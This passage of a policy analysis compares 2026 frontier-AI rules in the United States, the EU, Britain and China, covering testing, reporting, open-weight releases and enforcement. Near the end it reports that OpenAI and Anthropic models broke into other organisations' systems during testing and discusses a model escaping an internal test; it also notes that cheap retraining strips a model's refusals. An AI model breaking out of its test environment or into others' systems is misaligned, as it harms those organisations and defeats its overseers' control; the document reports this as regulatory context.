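### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

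On 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The draft relied on private auditors instead of government testers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a CAISI-licensed auditor to check it. The draft would have made CAISI permanent by law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, well above the $60 million in the Just Security proposal. Large developers would also have had to give the maintainers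 of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. The White House framework does not clearly offer maintainers that access.

Congress can also fund CAISI without passing any of these proposals. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin said he had already been working to get more money for the centre through the 2027 spending bills.

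On 23 July the same six members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and imposes more duties on larger developers.

| Developer | Size, over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
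| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a risk plan, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether its protections are adequate |

None of these developers would have to give the government a model to test or wait for a result. The licensed assessors would come closest to testing, because they could demand access to a very large developer's systems and records. But the developer would choose and pay its own assessor, and the bill protects assessors from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. An assessor could still lose its licence for missing a danger, so it has some reason to be strict.

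This bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, provided the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that first hosts a model and later publishes its weights would therefore usually owe a second public report. This is sensible because the hosted model's filters do not protect the downloadable copy. However, the developer could publish the report at the same time as the weights, too late for anyone outside the company to object.

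The bill is less clear about a developer whose model is no more dangerous than one people can already download. Help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available". The developer could argue that an equally capable Chinese model has already made the help public. But the bill separately excludes public information only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. The government could reply that, given this limit, Congress did not want developers to excuse one model by pointing to another.

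The bill's strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and could be renewed. The developer could get a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Violations could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

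These procedures are much better than those Anthropic faced in June. The bill would also make them the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, because he cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which Commerce could call a different ground.

Even if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, very large developers might not have to hire an assessor until September 2028 or later. The Commerce Department could take 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July.

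### An industry regulator and a disclosure rule

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan also based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

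Under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and the national laboratories to develop tests for hacking and biological threats, according to Claims Journal (2026). The White House version would put the SEC in charge of supervision, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Industry money could pay for specialists whom the government struggles to hire.

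A Lawfare essay lists compulsory membership as a key feature of such bodies and notes that Congress has used them for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Compulsory membership would be harder to impose on open-source developers because anyone may upload a model, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA generally can't keep dealing with the public. Congress would have to forbid non-members from publishing frontier models, which would raise the same free-speech problems as any licensing law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

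Open-source developers would also have reason to worry about who controlled the body. The largest closed developers would probably pay most of its costs and supply much of its expertise, and would benefit from rules that made it harder for competitors to give models away. Hassabis's independent board would reduce this risk, depending on who appointed it.

The administration had not announced a decision by early September, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) said the plan was reportedly still under consideration.

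On 26 October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had organised the September letter asking for the secret framework, proposed a narrower measure. The proposal, which is not a bill, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, DiMolfetta reported. Officials could learn from such disclosures that a company's research was speeding up, but not what a finished model could do.

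### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later training by the developer. The FRONTIER Act later used the same definition. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

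Every frontier developer must publish a report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions by the day it releases a new model. A large developer must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

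SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside evaluators and how far they were involved with each model, but it doesn't mandate testing or require the developer to give the state access to the model. If the developer promises a particular test in its plan, it must carry out that test. This would help with one weakness of the White House commitments of 2023, which companies could break without a legal penalty.

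Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they define large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

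New York will require faster incident reports, within 72 hours, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's financial regulator also gets broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator might use that power to ask for more information, but New York's Act, like California's, focuses on transparency and does not require developers to submit models for government testing.

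Both laws treat publishing a model's weights as releasing the model, so open developers must publish the same documents as closed ones. Neither law exempts open models or requires developers to do worst-case retraining before publishing the weights.

The FRONTIER Act and the two state laws all leave testing to the developer or someone it hires.

| Text | To report | To submit to government testing | To wait | To obtain approval | Status in early December 2026 |
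|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, on request | Yes | Unclear | No | Not enacted |
| June 2026 draft | Yes | No | No | No | Partly reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | No | Only under an emergency order | No | Not enacted |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | No | In force |
| RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | No | In force from 1 January 2027 |

### The earlier fight over SB 1047

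California nearly adopted a much stricter law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut the model down.

Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Developers could then comply, but the duty had almost no effect on a model once its weights were public.

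The dispute over derivatives was harder to settle. Meta and other critics argued that a developer should not be responsible for what strangers did to its model. Under the final bill, a person who altered a model became responsible for the result only if they had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm. That was hard on the developer, but removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so a bill that did not cover cheap alterations would have left out the most likely route to misuse.

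Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings. He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended targeted measures that balance the technology's benefits against its material risks. SB 53 followed that September, without the earlier bill's shutdown duty or its rule on derivatives.

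### A start-up and a university under two of the bills

Suppose an American start-up trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Over three years it has earned $80 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI development. It offers the model through its own servers on 1 March and publishes the weights on 12 March.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the start-up would have to join the federal programme before releasing the weights. It would probably have to join before 1 March, because the bill seems to count hosted access as deployment. If it refused and kept the model available throughout March, it would owe at least $31 million, more than a third of its revenue over the three years.

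Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would be a large developer because of its spending, even though its revenue is far below California's $500 million threshold. It would have to publish a risk plan, have a yearly audit, and submit a report on the model by 1 March and probably another by 12 March. It could publish the weights without showing them to any government tester.

Suppose a university downloads the weights, trains the model further on chemistry papers using 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and posts the result. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't define "substantially modifies" and has no exemption for universities or small budgets. If this training counts, the university faces the same minimum fine as the start-up. It could easily hand over its own version of the weights, but not the original training data, which it never had.

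The university is probably outside the FRONTIER Act, because it has itself used far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bill could be clearer, since a hostile reader might add the start-up's computing power to the university's. California's law avoids the problem by counting the computing power that the developer itself used or intended to use.

An emergency order would make the university's position less certain. Suppose the commerce secretary issues one against the start-up's model on 20 March, eight days after the start-up published the weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would also apply to any model made by altering those weights, including the university's. But it would bind only the start-up, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. The university downloaded the model on its own, so it could argue that it was free to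 keep its version online. If the secretary had issued the order on 11 March, the start-up could not have published the weights for the university to alter.

### Overriding state law and the politics of a mandate

Technology companies have sought a single federal standard to replace differing state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. Such lawsuits can overturn individual laws, but the president needs Congress to override state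 AI laws as a group.

The June draft would have suspended state laws aimed at AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois law as the override's targets. The override would also stop states from requiring developers to provide a model or its weights for an outside safety evaluation. If Congress passed the bill as written, no state could require government testing for catastrophic risks, and no federal law would require it either.

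Supporters reply that a federal law would extend the best state rules to the whole country. Trahan's office defended the June draft this way in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The argument is fair for the reporting rules, since a developer would have one set to follow, but weaker for testing, because states would lose a power that Congress had chosen not to use.

The draft had opponents in both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft was inadequate for the problem. Some companies also opposed it, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that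 many observers expected it to fail in committee or in the House.

Companies that support open weights are likely to resist a testing mandate more strongly than a reporting rule. Their open letter appeared the day after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, although nobody has shown a connection. The bill's required reports would cost a company like Nvidia or Meta little, but its emergency power could stop a release after the company had spent heavily on the model. Independent developers could join these companies in opposing a bill, as they did with SB 1047, even though a size threshold would exempt most of the independents.

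Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. Democratic committee leaders will decide which bills get hearings, and they may be less willing to give up state laws in exchange for federal reporting rules.

Any federal bill will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, which would take many Republican votes. Trump's June order avoided compulsory testing, and his December 2025 order called for light regulation. But he has an interest in a deal because only Congress can give him the general override of state law that he wants. His administration has also reportedly considered an industry regulator with compulsory powers. The easiest compromise would probably combine a limited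 override of state law with reporting and private audits, as the FRONTIER Act does. Members who wanted government testing could add a requirement that developers give CAISI access to the largest models before release. That requirement would have to apply before the weights were released to cover open models properly, even if the developer had already offered the model through its own servers.

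## Binding rules in the European Union, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and allows officials to test them too. Congress has not passed such a law. The act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based and whether they sell access or give the weights away. Publishing the weights can exempt a developer from some paperwork, but never from a duty to test.

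### What the open-source exemption covers

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text in force on 27 July 2026. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts open-source developers from the first two duties. Foreign open-source developers also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU, as other foreign providers must. Neither exemption applies if the model poses a systemic risk under the Act.

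Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as open-source only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute it without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses or extra permission above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence probably wouldn't qualify because it places conditions on some businesses. The developer may still sell optional support, verify who downloads the model and forbid seriously dangerous uses. Unlike the Open Source Initiative, the Commission doesn't ask for the training code.

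The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

| Duty | Open model, free licence, no systemic risk | Open model, restrictive licence, no systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is foreign | No | Yes | Yes |
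| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Cooperation with the Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The testing duty applies only to models with systemic risk, whether they are open or closed.

### Which open models cross the systemic-risk line

Under Article 51, a model poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and the American bills.

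A common estimate of the main training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these "active" parameters count. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion, and 14.8 trillion tokens:

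6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

Training V3 took a third of the computing set as the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so R1 probably falls below the threshold too, unless the later training took twice as much computing as the original run. The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the threshold. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the model would reach the threshold by using 56 billion parameters, or 2% of its total, for each token.

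The formula can understate the total. The European Commission also counts later training, the computing used to generate private synthetic data, and the training of any models that the developer merged into the new one. It doesn't count the computing used to train a stronger model whose answers the developer used as training data. A developer that trains heavily on the answers of a rival's model can therefore produce a quite capable model that stays below the threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model, but the developer would have no duty to report it.

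A developer that expects its model to reach the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may be due before training begins. The Commission could therefore learn about an open model months before anyone can download it, while American officials have no comparable right to be notified.

The developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to produce the evidence and must meet the extra duties until the Commission agrees. The Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason. It also doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability. The same kind of moving threshold would let trailing open models escape review in the United States, but in Europe the developer of such a model has to persuade the Commission first, and the Commission can consider how far the model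 exceeds the computing threshold.

### The developer's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, as part of this evaluation. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider runs or commissions the tests and doesn't have to show the model to a government tester before release.

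The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but following the code gives a company a straightforward way to show compliance. Under the safety chapter, signatories bring in qualified independent evaluators for each systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. A company that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none is also exempt, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

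The code has no separate regime for open weights, but several provisions affect them. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. For published weights, this comes close to requiring the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Signatories must protect the weights from theft only until they publish them. They also promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set themselves. A developer that found a serious danger and had no lasting safeguard against it would have to withhold the weights or break its promise, even though no official had decided against release.

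The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally receives the developer's safety report by the day of release. The code therefore does not guarantee the office time to read the report before people start downloading the model.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Non-signatories have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they comply. The European Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. It also plans to make allowances for the shortage of experienced outside evaluators, so a small open-source developer that can't find one is unlikely to be fined immediately.

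### The Commission's power to test

Article 92 lets regulators test models themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model if it can't tell from the developer's information whether the developer is complying. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate that risk. It must first consult a board of member states, and its request must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fine.

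The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules on access. Officials may ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. They may require logging to be switched off so that the developer can't see what they test. They may appoint outside experts, after checking whether the experts have recent contracts or shared ownership with the developer.

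A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can download the weights of a published model themselves, so they would need the power mainly to obtain training records, unreleased versions and the developer's retraining tools.

It is less clear whether the Commission can demand a model before its release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act does not cover unpublished weights. The Commission could answer that it treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run, and that the notification duty would make little sense if the Act ignored unreleased models. No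 court has ruled on the question.

The argument about unreleased models matters less when a developer releases a model in stages. Hosted access counts as putting the model on the market, so if Moonshot offered K3 to Europeans from 16 July, the Act applied to it 11 days before the weights came out. When hosted access and weights are released on the same day, as with Amazon's Ergo, the Commission would need to win that argument.

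The July regulation also allows emergency orders. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. In principle, this could stop an open release, but an alarming test result would not be enough without an apparent breach. A developer might challenge the order in court, because the Commission adopted the regulation under articles that let it set procedures for evaluations and fines, and blocking a release goes well beyond procedure.

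The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can add outside experts, and a scientific panel of 60 advises it, but it could hardly retrain every large open model as an attacker would.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Someone who alters a published model can become its provider, with a provider's duties. The European Commission suggests that this happens when the alteration uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the person altering it can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone who exceeds the limit when altering a systemic-risk model takes on all the testing duties.

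Hardly anyone who modifies an AI model will use enough computation to become a provider under EU rules. If a university retrained the largest Llama 3.1 model on chemistry papers using 10<sup>21</sup> operations, it would be far below the limit of about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is some 13,000 times as much. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

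The rule spares hospitals and universities a great deal of work, but it doesn't cover the cheap retraining that removes a model's refusals. The Commission justifies the limit partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and test for them. California's failed SB 1047 divided responsibility in much the same way, and Meta objected.

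A repository such as Hugging Face doesn't become the provider of models that others upload. The Act also doesn't clearly apply to hobbyists, because putting a model on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it is free.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering changes or a recall, and imposing fines. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

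A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The official texts of Articles 53 and 92 show no changes from the package.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says officials asked how developers protect their models from theft and how much access they give outside evaluators. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen,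 the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients. Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, were among the companies that did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had been contacted.

The known cases involve American developers of closed models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that both companies received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from an internal test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) both raise this doubt. The issue is closely related to whether officials can demand an unreleased model, so the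 outcome could also affect developers of open models.

Asked about the incidents in September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had announced no fine, recall or compulsory evaluation under the new powers, and no action aimed at an open model.

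### How a fine reaches a company with no EU business

The Act applies to foreign developers, and the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. For Alphabet it would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a start-up.

Fines against foreign developers may be hard to collect. National authorities can enforce a Commission fine against bank accounts and other property inside the EU, but a start-up in Beijing that posts weights on an American website may have none there, and courts outside Europe generally don't collect another government's penalties. Foreign providers must appoint a representative whom the Commission can contact, but the representative may not have the money to pay a fine, and a developer willing to ignore the Act can also refuse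 to appoint one.

European privacy regulators have already had trouble enforcing their rules against foreign companies. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no European office, more than €90 million in total. Clearview disputed that European law applied to it, and the authorities have struggled to collect the fines. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company also disputed that European law applied to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its models.

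The Commission has more influence when a developer wants European customers. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that European companies have been moving to Chinese open models, partly because of Washington's brief shutdown of Fable. Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. A customer of that size can demand proof of compliance. Alibaba also has revenue to protect because it sells cloud services in Europe. A developer whose only European users download its weights for free faces much less pressure.

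A developer can also state clearly that its model is not for the European market. The European Commission then considers any company that builds the model into a product sold in Europe to be the provider. Officials can fine that company, but it may know little about how the model was trained. The exclusion would not stop people in Europe from downloading the model.

### Britain's promised law

Britain has no such law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans, repeated the aim. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the institute now called UK AISI an independent public body. By early December 2026, Parliament had not passed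 a law to do either, so UK AISI still tests models only with developers' agreement.

A British law modelled on the AI Act would strengthen the institute's position with companies that sell in Britain. It might not have secured access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, because only American organisations could use the model then and it was arguably not on the British market. A law that applied to models before they reached the market might cover it, but Britain would then be asking an American company to defy the White House.

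A British fine, like a European one, would affect only open-model developers that do business there. Parliament could do more by imposing legal duties on the cloud companies that host open models for British customers.

### Chinese filing rules

China regulates AI services before launch more strictly than the other governments do, but mostly for a different purpose. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice the company cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing, so the requirement works like a licence.

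A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the assessment. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subverting state power to discrimination and infringement of privacy. It must also keep a list of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those tested. The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and officials may test the model with their own questions. Little in the assessment would show whether a model can write exploits or help with a pathogen.

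The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop models without offering such a service, so uploading weights to a foreign website does not in itself require a filing. Moonshot and DeepSeek must file for their chatbots, so the underlying models may go through the assessment anyway. The published weights need no separate test, and nobody has to check what the model can do after hostile retraining. The 2024 standard affects open models indirectly, because a company that builds a public service on someone else's model must use one already on file.

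Foreign developers rarely face these duties directly. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules, and China already blocks Hugging Face.

Beijing also has ample informal power over its own developers. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that might have reached Anthropic. The investigation concerned data rather than model safety, but companies under that kind of scrutiny would be unlikely to refuse a request to hold back a release.

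### The draft export controls and published weights

The Chinese government has begun to consider limiting foreign access to Chinese companies' best AI models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss such limits. The options went as far as barring public release. Days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, and in the same speech called for monitoring and early-warning systems for AI.

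On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The US Commerce Department took almost the opposite approach in June, when it treated access to a hosted model as an export.

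The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Together, these provisions suggest that a developer could freely share weights that were already public but might need a licence, on easier terms, to publish a restricted model for the first time. If the final rules work that way, China would have a form of approval for open releases that the United States and Britain lack. Approval would not necessarily involve a safety test, since an official could decide on grounds of trade or national advantage, though the ministry gives preventing misuse as one aim. The ministry also says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

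Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, so the draft has not ended open releases. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered first.

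The controls could also interfere with foreign testing. If the AI Office asked a Chinese developer for unreleased weights under Article 92, sending them might count as an export that needs the Chinese government's permission. Huxiu describes Chinese developers as caught between European rules and their own government's limits on sending frontier weights abroad. A developer could satisfy both sides by letting European officials test the model on servers in China, but the officials would have to trust the developer's machines.
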